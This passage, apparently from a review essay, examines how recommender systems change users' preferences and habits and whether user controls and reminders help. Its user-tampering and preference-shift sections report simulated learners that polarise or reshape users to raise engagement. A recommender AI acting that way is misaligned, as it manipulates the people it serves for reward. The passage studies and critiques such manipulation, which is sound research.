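In the classic demonstration of the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, someone attended a course at Oregon State University in 1968 covered in a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. Much of the later research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. This ensures that participants have no earlier experience of the stimuli, but it also means the results tell us little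 about recommendation feeds.

A more relevant experiment repeatedly showed people pictures of invented products with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. Items that play in the background may therefore shift tastes more than items people notice.

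Operant conditioning is learning from reward and punishment. In B. F. Skinner's experiment, a hungry rat received food when it pressed a button and a small electric shock when it didn't, and it pressed more and more often. Curmei and colleagues translate this into a surprise, *s*, which is positive when an item beats the user's recent average and negative when it falls short:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\kappa\,|s_t|\,\bigl(\operatorname{sgn}(s_t)\,c_t-\theta_t\bigr)$$

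A pleasant surprise moves the user towards the item, and a disappointment moves her towards its opposite. In simulations, a system that always shows the highest-scoring item produces cycles. Her enthusiasm grows until her expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then makes her gradually grow bored, and eventually something else surprises her. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They also concede that applying findings about rats' behaviour to people's preferences takes some interpretation.

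Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to its usual level. Brickman's study asked lottery winners and people with paraplegia about their happiness, and reported that winning the lottery or becoming paralysed had made a negligible difference. The formula for hedonic adaptation replaces the item in the mere-exposure equation with a fixed baseline, so the user's tastes drift back to that baseline whatever the system shows.

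Experiments with media are shorter but find sizeable effects. People's liking for a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and their liking for paintings fell by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds. But these people were tiring of the particular song or painting in front of them, so ordinary boredom explains the results at least as well as a drift in preferences that happens regardless of content.

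Mere exposure and adaptation can also work against each other. If exposure moves the user's taste a tenth of the way towards sport at each step, and adaptation moves it a hundredth of the way back to its original value of −0.5, her taste for sport settles at about 0.86. Adaptation this weak barely limits the shift. It also reverses it slowly. If the system then stops showing sport and only adaptation acts, undoing half of the change takes 69 steps.

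Curmei and colleagues also construct a policy that scores well by shifting its users' tastes. It recommends only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved, which leads the user repeatedly around the range of content. For users who respond to mere exposure, this policy beats a standard one on both average ratings and the variety of items consumed. A platform that tracked engagement and diversity would adopt it, even though at each step it withholds any item that might move the user's tastes back.

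### Forecasting a shift before it happens

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a platform's logs to learn how users' tastes change, instead of writing the formulas by hand. A neural network takes the record of what the platform offered a user and what she picked, and outputs an estimate of her current preferences. The researchers assume a rule for how preferences turn into choices, a version of the noisy-choice formula that Chan and colleagues used. They train the network until its estimates, combined with this rule, predict her next pick.

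The trained model can then forecast the effect of a policy that nobody has deployed. The policy recommends a list of items, the model simulates the user's choice, that choice is added to the user's history, and the network updates its prediction. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for each user.

To judge the forecast, the researchers compare it with "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. They use two baselines. One is the user's starting preferences, θ<sub>0</sub>. The other is how her preferences would evolve with a recommender that shows items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. If *c<sub>t</sub>* · θ is the engagement that her chosen item would produce under preferences θ, the new objective is

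$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[c_t\cdot\theta_t+\nu_1\,c_t\cdot\theta_0+\nu_2\,c_t\cdot\theta^{\text{random}}_t\right]$$

The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two measure how well the same items would have suited the person she was, and the person she would have become with a random feed. The designer chooses the weights ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub>, and the researchers weighted all three terms equally.

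The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. These users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. The researchers also made users' choices less random when their preferences were near either of two points on the circle, so a policy could earn more engagement by moving preferences there. The table shows each policy's total score when both training and scoring used the simulation's true rules.

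| Items scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy raised engagement by 31 per cent over the myopic policy. But users got almost nothing from what they watched, judged by the preferences they started with. The long-horizon policy had moved their preferences into one small region of the circle. The myopic policy moved them the same way, but not as far.

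The penalty reversed most of this. It also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30 per cent drop that a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. The loss is about 8 per cent compared with the myopic policy, which is closer to what most platforms run.

A real platform would have to use the learned model for both training and scoring. In that version, the model scored the unpenalised policy at 7.17, when its true score was 3.36, and the penalised policy at 15.15, when its true score was 15.52. The model still ranked the two policies correctly, but it greatly overestimated the score of the unpenalised policy, which was the one that most needed flagging.

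### Which baseline?

How well the penalty works depends on its baseline. In the example of topics A and B, suppose the planner's objective gains a term of equal weight that scores each showing by the user's starting tastes. A now scores 1.2 each time, while B scores 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and then 1.4 from the fourth showing on. The planner still switches to B, but only if it plans at least seven steps ahead instead of four. Doubling the weight of the starting tastes prevents the switch at any horizon, so if B is the cello, the user never takes it up.

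With the random feed as the baseline, the extra term ends up rewarding the same shift that it penalised under the first baseline. This happens because a random feed shows B half the time, so B reaches its full appeal after about six steps on average. From then on, the "natural" tastes favour B as well.

A random feed also influences users. Under mere exposure, it pulls everyone towards the average item in the catalogue, so if most of the catalogue is celebrity gossip, the method would count a growing taste for gossip as natural. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how a person would change if she knew all the available content and could take it all in. No such person exists, so they offer the random feed as a rough substitute. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless changes.

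Both baselines also include the user's biases. The network infers preferences from what users choose, and Carroll and colleagues note that these are momentary preferences, which don't capture what someone wants in the long run. A late-night viewer's starting preferences, for example, include her weakness for watching one more clip. A policy that stays close to those preferences will keep catering to that weakness without making it worse.

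### A path that runs through the user

A causal diagram can show when a policy could earn more reward by changing a user, even without a detailed model of how people change. In the diagram in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), squares represent the system's decisions, circles represent facts about the world, and diamonds represent rewards. An arrow means that one thing affects another.

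The diagram needs a hidden circle for the user's opinions and interests, because users with identical platform records can differ in both. For example, two students may have clicked on the same three articles about university politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. An article about national politics will probably interest only the first.

A recommendation can affect the system's reward in two ways. It can prompt a response from the user, which the system records and which determines the reward. Designers want the system to earn reward this way. The recommendation can also change the user's opinions, which affects how she responds to a later recommendation and therefore the later reward. A policy that counts only the next reward gains nothing from changing her opinions, because the effect on reward comes at least one step later.

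Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can influence users' hidden opinions and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A policy "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. In that world, topic B would stay at 0.4 and no planner would show it. The four-step planner therefore exploits user tampering, but the two-step planner does not. The definition is exact and doesn't refer to intentions, but it covers recommendations that get a user interested in the cello as well as those that draw a user into conspiracy theories.

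The simulated feed has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user has some chance of clicking on each source. For a strongly left-wing user, for example, the chance is 40 per cent for the left-wing source and 10 per cent for each of the others. Posts from the opposing side make a partisan user more partisan, which is a simplified version of an effect found in some studies of social media. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, makes 30 recommendations to each user.

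It learned a policy with three phases. In the first quarter, the policy mostly tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it showed mainly posts from the opposing side, which few users clicked. By the second half, the user had become more partisan, and the policy showed posts from the user's own side. It treated partisan users who weren't in its training the same way, but left centrists alone because it had no way to shift them.

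Showing the strongly left-wing user seven opposing posts loses about two clicks (7 × 0.3). If those posts raised her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40 to 75 per cent, the highest the simulation allows, the last 15 posts would get about five more clicks.

But a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending ten posts at random and then keeping to whichever source had done best. A platform could apparently have given up the manipulation with little loss of reward, yet the algorithm learned to manipulate users every time the researchers retrained it. An optimiser can polarise users for a small gain because its objective doesn't count polarisation as a harm.

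One proposed remedy is to model the user's interests at the start and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, so that it gets no reward for changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model would become outdated. If a user became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep treating her as if she hadn't. Using starting preferences as a baseline has the same basic problem.

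### Habit as a stock

Repeated use can also change how much someone wants to use the app at all. Economists describe this with the kind of habit stock, *S*, that Allcott and colleagues used for phones:

$$S_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,S_t+C_t$$

Here *C* is today's use and δ is the fraction of the stock that fades each day. The stock makes additional use today more attractive (reinforcement) and lowers satisfaction overall (tolerance).

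An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Let half of the stock fade each day, and let a day's satisfaction be

$$u=C-\tfrac{1}{2}C^2+\tfrac{1}{4}CS-0.6\,S$$

A user who thinks only about today chooses *C* = 1 + *S*/4. Her stock grows until it levels off at 4.

| | First day | Once the habit has formed |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0 | 4 |
| Use that feels best today | 1 | 2 |
| Satisfaction if she uses the app | 0.5 | −0.4 |
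| Satisfaction if she stays away | 0 | −2.4 |

Her use has doubled and her satisfaction has fallen below zero. Her craving, measured as the gap between using the app and staying away, has grown from 0.5 to 2. A platform that compared her days with and without the app would conclude that its benefit to her had quadrupled.

If she quits, the first days are worse than if she had carried on, and the benefits of the lower stock take about 12 days to make up for them. In a week-long trial, she would appear better off with the app. The deactivation trials described earlier lasted at least four weeks, which is long enough for this imaginary user but might not be for someone whose habit fades more slowly.

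### Fitting the stock to short videos

*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a stock in the logs of short-video apps. One dataset covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million views. The other, from Kuaishou, covers 1,411 users, almost all of whom had been shown each of 3,327 videos. A gap of more than an hour starts a new session.

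The researchers replace satisfaction with a preference score, the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video that the user watched. They then fit

$$\text{preference score}=aC-\tfrac{1}{2}bC^2+wCT$$

where *C* is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and *T* is the discounted stock of earlier watch time. A positive *w* means that earlier viewing makes the current video more engaging, and Xu and colleagues read it as the strength of addiction. They find a positive average in both datasets. From the ratio of *a* to *b*, they estimate that engagement climbs for 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 in the second before fatigue sets in.

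Comparisons with other services fit the idea that short video is unusual. Xu and colleagues find almost no such pattern in data from the shopping site Taobao. On a service that mixes formats, the climb lasts about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. Among short-video users, *w* is close to zero for those with fewer than 100 views and highest for those with 100 to 200. The heaviest users have a moderate *w* but a longer climb.

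Calling this addiction goes beyond the data, which would look much the same if a person warmed to a good feed over five minutes and then left. Watch time appears on both sides of the equation, since finishing more of a video means watching it for longer. The curve rises and then falls because the researchers chose a formula with that shape. In their main analysis, a video's weight in the stock falls by 90% at each step, so most of the stock comes from a single video and very little accumulates. The equation also has no separate term for tolerance, so it doesn't test the more worrying half of the theory.

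Xu and colleagues also conclude that younger users are more susceptible. But their figures for young, middle-aged and older users (35.9, 34.1 and 30.0 per cent) add up to 100, so they appear to be each age group's share of addicted users. We can infer little about risk from these shares without knowing the age mix of all users.

The researchers then trained a language model to imitate users' watch times, with the fitted equation as its reward. They used the model to simulate watch times for the same sessions after two algorithms had reordered the videos to balance the categories. The peak came at about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and *w* turned negative. The researchers recommend this kind of reordering for teenagers.

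The result is partly circular, because the same equation trained the simulated viewers and scored them. A shorter climb could also mean that the reordered sessions were duller. For adult users, Xu and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the simulator to schedule content so that people keep coming back without burning out, so the measure of habit can serve different goals depending on who uses it.

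### Users who plan and users who repeat

Two simulations by overlapping teams of researchers in Milan pair a user who forms habits with a recommender that learns. In Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, the user has a habitual part, which repeats what has paid off before, and a planning part, which works out consequences from a mental map of her situation. Her actions depend on a weighted average of the two. Brief use of the app is mostly harmless, but long use brings after-effects. The recommender learns by trial and error which of four kinds of content she accepts most readily.

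The more weight planning has relative to habit, the fewer users become addicted. But when the researchers prevented users' planning from taking the healthy state into account, many more became addicted, even with planning and habit weighted equally. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, foresight protected users because they knew what a visit was worth. Someone who has forgotten what an evening without the app is like may plan carefully and still keep using it.

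Bolis and colleagues use "addicted" broadly, for any simulated user who isn't following the best policy, including one who hasn't found it yet.

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) add a second module to the recommender. The first module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The second earns a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long.

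With a recommender built only for engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted, while those for whom little was addictive gradually left. Adding the second module produced more balanced use, but many users left over time. Slowing down the engagement module helped. Letting both modules learn from every interaction helped further, and Livella and colleagues report less addiction-like behaviour with no loss of engagement. They give no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much a platform would gain. The loss of users in the simpler version would worry any company, because a recommender can't moderate use by people who have left.

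### Systems that never look ahead

Even a myopic policy, which doesn't plan ahead, may change what users want. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study from Facebook and Harvard, shows why. The system in the study only tries to predict what the user will like. It shows high-scoring items more often and corrects its estimate after each response.

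The researchers assume that users' preferences drift slightly beyond the system's prediction. With the lowest sensitivity they tried, a user predicted to have a 62 per cent chance of liking an item actually has a 69 per cent chance. The system raises its estimate, and she moves ahead of it again. The gap shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points by the time the prediction reaches 88 per cent, but it never closes. For items she is likely to reject, the same process lowers both the prediction and her actual chance of liking them. The researchers prove that the system and the user never settle into a stable balance.

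In simulations, this process led users with an initial interest in problematic videos to more and more of them by way of borderline items, even when problematic videos made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue.

The proof depends heavily on its assumption about how tastes drift. In the model, a user's true taste always lies just beyond the system's current estimate of it, so a mistaken estimate that she likes boxing would make her like boxing. Curmei and colleagues object to models in which the estimate affects the user directly, since the system can influence her only through the items she sees.

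Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Facebook video recommender. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For a treatment group of 37,000, they cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

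This suggests that the recommender had been showing these people more of the content than was good even for engagement. It doesn't show that their tastes had changed, because the system may have overestimated a mild interest that never grew. People may also be less willing to like or comment on borderline nudity than on other videos, in which case interactions could rise after the system showed less of it without anyone being happier.

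### How far this applies to real people

The main objection to this research is that most of it relies on simulations whose designers built in the change in preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who become polarised when shown opposing posts, and Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Such work shows that a policy will find a shift that raises its reward if one exists, but it can't show that one exists for real users.

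Evidence from real platforms is more reassuring. Curmei and colleagues cite audits which found that algorithms recommended more diverse content than people chose on their own, and that real systems lacked the strong polarising effects that theoretical models predict. The Facebook and Instagram experiment by Guess and colleagues, described earlier, also found that ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over three months. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2014) in which film recommendations grew narrower over time, but the people who followed them had a good experience.

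Some experimental results suggest that users' preferences do change. In the product experiment, each exposure raised attractiveness by about 3 per cent of the scale's range. If topic B gained appeal at that rate, a planner would have to plan 14 steps ahead to switch to it, which is still less than an evening's scrolling. At the slower rate for conspicuous exposure, it would have to plan 82 steps ahead. Nobody knows whether the effect on the attractiveness of product shapes carries over to videos, or whether the gains would continue for that long. But an optimiser that plans far enough ahead can benefit from small shifts. The phone experiment also found habit formation, which is further evidence that past use changes people, although it varied how much they used the apps, not what the apps showed them.

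A myopic system can also arrive at topic B by accident, so the danger isn't limited to the few platforms that use long horizons. Suppose the system fills one slot in ten with a topic picked at random, to keep its data fresh. B then appears about once in 20 slots. By its third appearance, after about 60 slots, it draws a response of 0.8, and the system favours it over A after the next round of retraining. Lankireddy and colleagues find something similar in a mathematical model of a system designed as if tastes were fixed. The system still shifts users' tastes, and it can polarise them if it relies too heavily on what has already worked.

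Planning matters most when shifting users' preferences reduces reward at first, as with the opposing political posts. A myopic system will accept that loss only by accident. But it will immediately recommend something that is rewarding from the start, such as a clip that leaves users wanting more and also builds a habit.

Companies can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. If engineers compare versions of a myopic policy and keep the one with the best retention after three months, their choice favours any version that happens to change users in ways that raise retention over that period. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), whom Kasirzadeh and Evans cite, studied such shifts in systems trained by a similar selection process.

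The point about retraining suggests that more kinds of systems might change people, but it also rests largely on theory and simulation. Field studies need to distinguish changes in users from changes in the system's estimates of them. A platform could randomly assign users to two policies for several months, then offer both groups the same selection of videos, chosen without regard to their histories. Any systematic difference in what they picked would have to come from the users. Facebook had already given two groups of 37,000 different feeds for three weeks, so giving both groups identical feeds for a day at the end could have shown whether a taste for borderline videos fades when the feed stops supplying them.

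## Can users correct the system, and do reminders and controls help?

A user who dislikes how her feed is changing can try to correct it by skipping tempting videos so that the system offers fewer of them, pressing a "not interested" button, or describing what she would rather see. The platform can also remind her to stop watching. But these remedies rely on the user, whose bias is the problem, and the system learns from her attempts to correct it as it learns from all her behaviour.

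### Steering by refusal

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali models a user who tries to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. System 2 decides whether to accept each item, and system 1 decides how long she stays with it. For example, a user might play music while she works. She picks a song, and the service keeps playing others until she chooses something else. Calm music would help her work, but a favourite singer distracts her and keeps her listening for longer.

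In Shirali's model, the user first commits to a rule for how often she accepts each kind of item, and the algorithm responds with whatever produces the most engagement. Shirali assumes that the algorithm has enough data to know the rules people follow.

Suppose the singer holds her for 10 steps on average when she accepts, and calm music holds her for 4. If she always accepts calm music, each offer of it produces 4 steps. If she accepts the singer with probability *f*, each offer of the singer produces 10*f* steps. The algorithm does better with calm music only if

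$$10f<4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f<0.4$$

To make the algorithm switch, she therefore has to accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time. If she turns down every second offer, the singer still averages 5 steps per offer, so the algorithm does not switch.

At the start of a session, the algorithm also doesn't know what kind of user she is. If enough other users want the singer, it begins with the singer, and she has to refuse in order to set herself apart. Suppose calm music is worth 5 to her each time and the singer is worth 4. Refusing costs her 4 now, and gains her 1 on every later offer once the algorithm has switched. This is worthwhile only if her own planning horizon is longer than

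$$1+\frac{\text{cost of refusing}}{\text{gain per later offer}}=1+\frac{4}{1}=5\text{ offers}$$

which corresponds to a discount factor above 0.8. Below this critical horizon, her best plan is to accept the singer every time, and the algorithm goes on offering the singer. She moved first, yet she ends up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali calls the required horizon the burden of alignment.

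The user must look furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good as the alternative. If the singer were worth 4.5, she would have to look 10 offers ahead, but if the singer were worth 1, only 1.25. A user with enough foresight takes a single loss when she refuses, whereas one without it loses a little on every offer, indefinitely.

A small button for showing disinterest lowers the burden, even though clicking it takes effort. Suppose that effort reduces her payoff by 0.1. Clicking tells the algorithm what kind of user she is, because users who want the singer have no reason to make the effort. She can still accept the singer just under 40 per cent of the time. Her initial sacrifice falls from 4 to about 2.5, made up of 2.4 for the songs she turns down and 0.1 for the click. The critical horizon falls from 5 offers to 3.5.

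The listener still has to refuse the singer herself after clicking the button, because an algorithm that maximises engagement uses the click only to predict what she will do. Even if the data showed that she preferred calm music but would accept the singer every time, the algorithm would still play the singer.

The user in Shirali's model also knows what each item is worth to her, and her system 2 can decide on every offer. The second assumption is optimistic for a feed where the next video starts automatically. The model also assumes foresight, which people with present bias use least when it matters. Participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues knew they would later be paid to use their apps less, but barely prepared for it.

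### People who train their feeds

Boutilier and colleagues expected most users not to behave strategically. They thought any strategic behaviour would be limited, and that it would often be meant to help favourite creators. Later experimental evidence suggests that they underestimated strategic behaviour.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and gave it to 750 participants. They controlled the actual recommendations and varied what participants believed about them. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end of the study. The others heard only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned.

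Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed people's behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described strategies they used on real platforms, such as ignoring songs they liked so that the system wouldn't play too many similar ones, browsing in a private window, or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

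As with the deliberate clicks described earlier, a platform can't assume that a listener who skips a song dislikes it, and data collected under one algorithm may not predict how the same people behave under another. Cen and colleagues distinguish such strategic behaviour from the inner conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, since a listener with perfect self-control might still skip a song to protect her later recommendations. But skipping can also help with self-control when the song is a guilty pleasure.

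The experiment shows that people adjust their behaviour, but adjusting it correctly is harder. The participants had a description of the algorithm, while users of real platforms mostly have to guess how theirs works. For example, liking dozens of videos will change a user's feed very little if the service mainly counts watch time.

Steering also burdens some users more than others. Cen and colleagues describe work by Haupt and colleagues (2023), which found that strategic users exaggerate what sets them apart from people with other tastes, and that this affects minorities in particular. Shirali's model shows why: the worker turns down a singer she quite likes because accepting would make her look like the majority, while a user with majority tastes doesn't have to give anything up to get what she wants.

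### A reminder that kept people up

Platforms can offer help that requires less effort from the user, such as a message telling her that it is late. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report a large randomised test of such a message on one of China's biggest short-video platforms. Each day, the average user there receives about 400 videos and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

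Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most of them under thirty seconds, that gently told viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users and kept the ordinary ranking for the rest. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it ended for each user once they had received one. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day.

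During the campaign, 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. Daily data for the campaign week show that the treatment group used the app 2.18 per cent more than the control group overall and 14.75 per cent more late at night. The table gives the researchers' weekly estimates, which differ slightly.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
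|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| First week after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Fourth week after | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Eighth week after | +3.6% | no significant difference |

These figures average over everyone in the treatment group, most of whom never received a reminder. If the whole effect came from people who received a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip, which is a good reason to replicate the study.

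Luo and colleagues checked that the boost worked only where it should. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, the two groups behaved alike. Among people who hadn't used it at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treatment group, though the difference was only marginally significant. The reminder may have slightly discouraged people who weren't in the habit of staying up.

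### What the recommender learned from the reminders

According to the researchers, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign made it show more, and users' responses became new training data. The system then gave them feeds that suited them better, and they stayed longer.

The composition of the feeds supports this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group. The share was also 2.5 per cent larger for anime and 0.6 per cent larger for celebrity entertainment, but 2.4 per cent smaller for books. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment. The platform had stopped boosting the reminders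 by then, so the boost itself can't explain these differences.

The clips might instead have worked as advertisements, making people keener on celebrities and related topics. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured the proportion of recommended videos that people watched. An advertising effect should have raised it most in categories related to celebrities, but it rose in almost every category, and not especially in those. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign did not touch, stayed the same, so it is also less likely that the clips made people more attached to the whole app. The researchers accept that they can't completely rule out an advertising effect.

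Their other evidence is weaker. They expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had most to learn about them. The estimates match this, with relative gains in celebrity recommendations of 1.1 and 1.7 per cent for the two middle groups and almost nothing for the group that had received the most. But the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

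Habit could also explain part of the persistence, since a week of late nights may lead to more late nights. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, not rearrange 38 categories of content. But if people receive a different mix of videos at 3 a.m. than at noon, watching more at night would by itself change their daily mix. Learning by the recommender remains the best single explanation of the results, but a cleaner test would show everyone the reminders and exclude half of the users' responses from training.

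The experiment also can't separate the effect of the advice to sleep from the effect of the celebrities who gave it. A third group that saw the same celebrities talking about something else would have shown whether the advice itself helped. The researchers also didn't measure whether the extra viewing was worthwhile. A better-matched feed could benefit people, but the campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, and much of the extra viewing took place in hours when a present-biased user would have planned to be asleep.

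The reminder was a video in the feed, so the system ranked it and recorded users' responses to it, as with any other video. A message outside the feed, with no effect on training, would avoid that particular problem. The voluntary time limits in the phone experiment operated outside the apps and reduced use. Breaks scheduled by the platform could backfire in the same way as the reminders if the recommender learned from people's reactions to the breaks.

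### Asking for something else

A request states a preference directly, without requiring the system to infer it from what the user refuses. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type what they want in ordinary language, and add a term for the request to the usual ranking score:

$$\text{score}=\text{ordinary score}+w\times\text{fit with the request}$$

The weight *w* sets how much the request counts relative to predicted engagement. Having a large language model judge every item for every request would take too long, so the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate its judgements. Each new request then needs only one quick calculation before the system compares it with the whole catalogue. The system can therefore find items for a request that the ordinary system would never have shortlisted.

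Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tested it. Each spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to look for films, and another eight using those filters plus typed requests. The order varied between participants.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
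| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6, no significant difference |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16%, no significant difference |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests gave people more control without reducing engagement. However, the study had only 19 participants, so it could have missed a substantial drop in engagement. It also set *w* at 0.995, which gave requests almost all the influence. A company that sells advertisements might give them less.

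The study shows that people can describe films they wish they wanted to watch, but not that they would watch them when something lighter was available. For present bias, this is the more serious limit. Marking a film "Interested" is like adding it to a rental list, and Quickflix's customers also chose worthy films for some future evening, then left them unwatched.

Meta has tested a similar idea on a much larger scale. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that accepts typed or spoken instructions, keeps an editable record of them, and removes items that conflict with them. They report that it improved the relevance of feeds and users' sentiment in live experiments. The system still ranks the remaining items partly by predicted engagement, alongside the user's instructions, and neither result shows that people regretted less of the time they spent.

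### Reflection inside the feed

Requests help only if people remember to make them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people for their preferences while they scroll. A user can tell it to show more of a topic or avoid one. If she dislikes a video game clip after watching several, the extension may suggest adding video games to the topics to avoid. It also prompts her to say whether particular videos match what she meant, and summarises what she has been watching.

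Compass then makes many of the adjustments to her feed for her. When fewer than 6 per cent of recent videos match a topic she wants, it finds, watches and likes such videos in a background tab to give YouTube's algorithm signals she might have forgotten to send. If this doesn't work, it puts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos on topics she wants to avoid.

The researchers gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The simpler version let users create the same kinds of preferences on a separate page. It adjusted the feed once when a user created a preference, and after that only when they pressed a button.

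Participants with Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Topics they wanted made up 49.3 per cent of their feeds and 58.7 per cent of their watch time, compared with 20.3 per cent and 21.0 per cent in the other group. They also rated their sense of control higher, at 5.28 out of 7 compared with 4.19.

Participants with Compass rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups reported the same awareness of what they were consuming, and they did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw or watched. This last result is little evidence of whether avoiding topics works, because both versions hid unwanted videos.

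Barua and colleagues call their findings suggestive because their sample was small and recruited through personal contacts. Most of what Compass achieved also came from work it did itself. It ran about 21.5 background simulations per person, compared with 5.9 for the simpler version. Users of the simpler version pressed the button fewer than twice on average, and one forgot the system existed.

Participants mostly asked for topics such as football or New York restaurants, and seldom mentioned pace or compulsive use. Someone whose feed shows the football they asked for can still stay up too late watching it. Purposeful scrolling and time well spent, the measures closest to overuse, were among those that showed no clear improvement.

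### Who uses the controls?

Carroll and colleagues cite findings that users rarely press buttons such as "See less often", and that the buttons often do little when pressed. Barua and colleagues report that many people never discover the settings platforms offer, and that even motivated users gradually forget to return to them. On platforms that let people build their own feeds, only a small fraction do.

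People have good reason to ignore controls that have no effect, so low use doesn't prove that they don't care about their feeds. In *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for designing feeds, participants cared more about being able to predict and see what each control did than about how many controls they had. They wanted simple controls to use while reading and more complicated ones for occasional setup.

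Users' approval of controls can also reflect a bias. Some participants in *PILOT* tried a version with fewer features after a fuller one, and four of five named something they wanted back. This could be loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losing something more heavily than gaining it. A platform that adds a control and later tests removing it may overestimate how much people needed it.

People keep using feeds that someone else has built well. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky that people found on their own and kept using. Bluesky's users are an unusually favourable audience because they are used to choosing between algorithms. Choosing a feed once also takes far less effort than correcting one every day.

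### How much can be left to the user?

Users can often say what they want when they have time to think, but they find it much harder to repeat it every time they are tempted. An algorithm that learns from behaviour gives their lapses as much weight as their resolutions.

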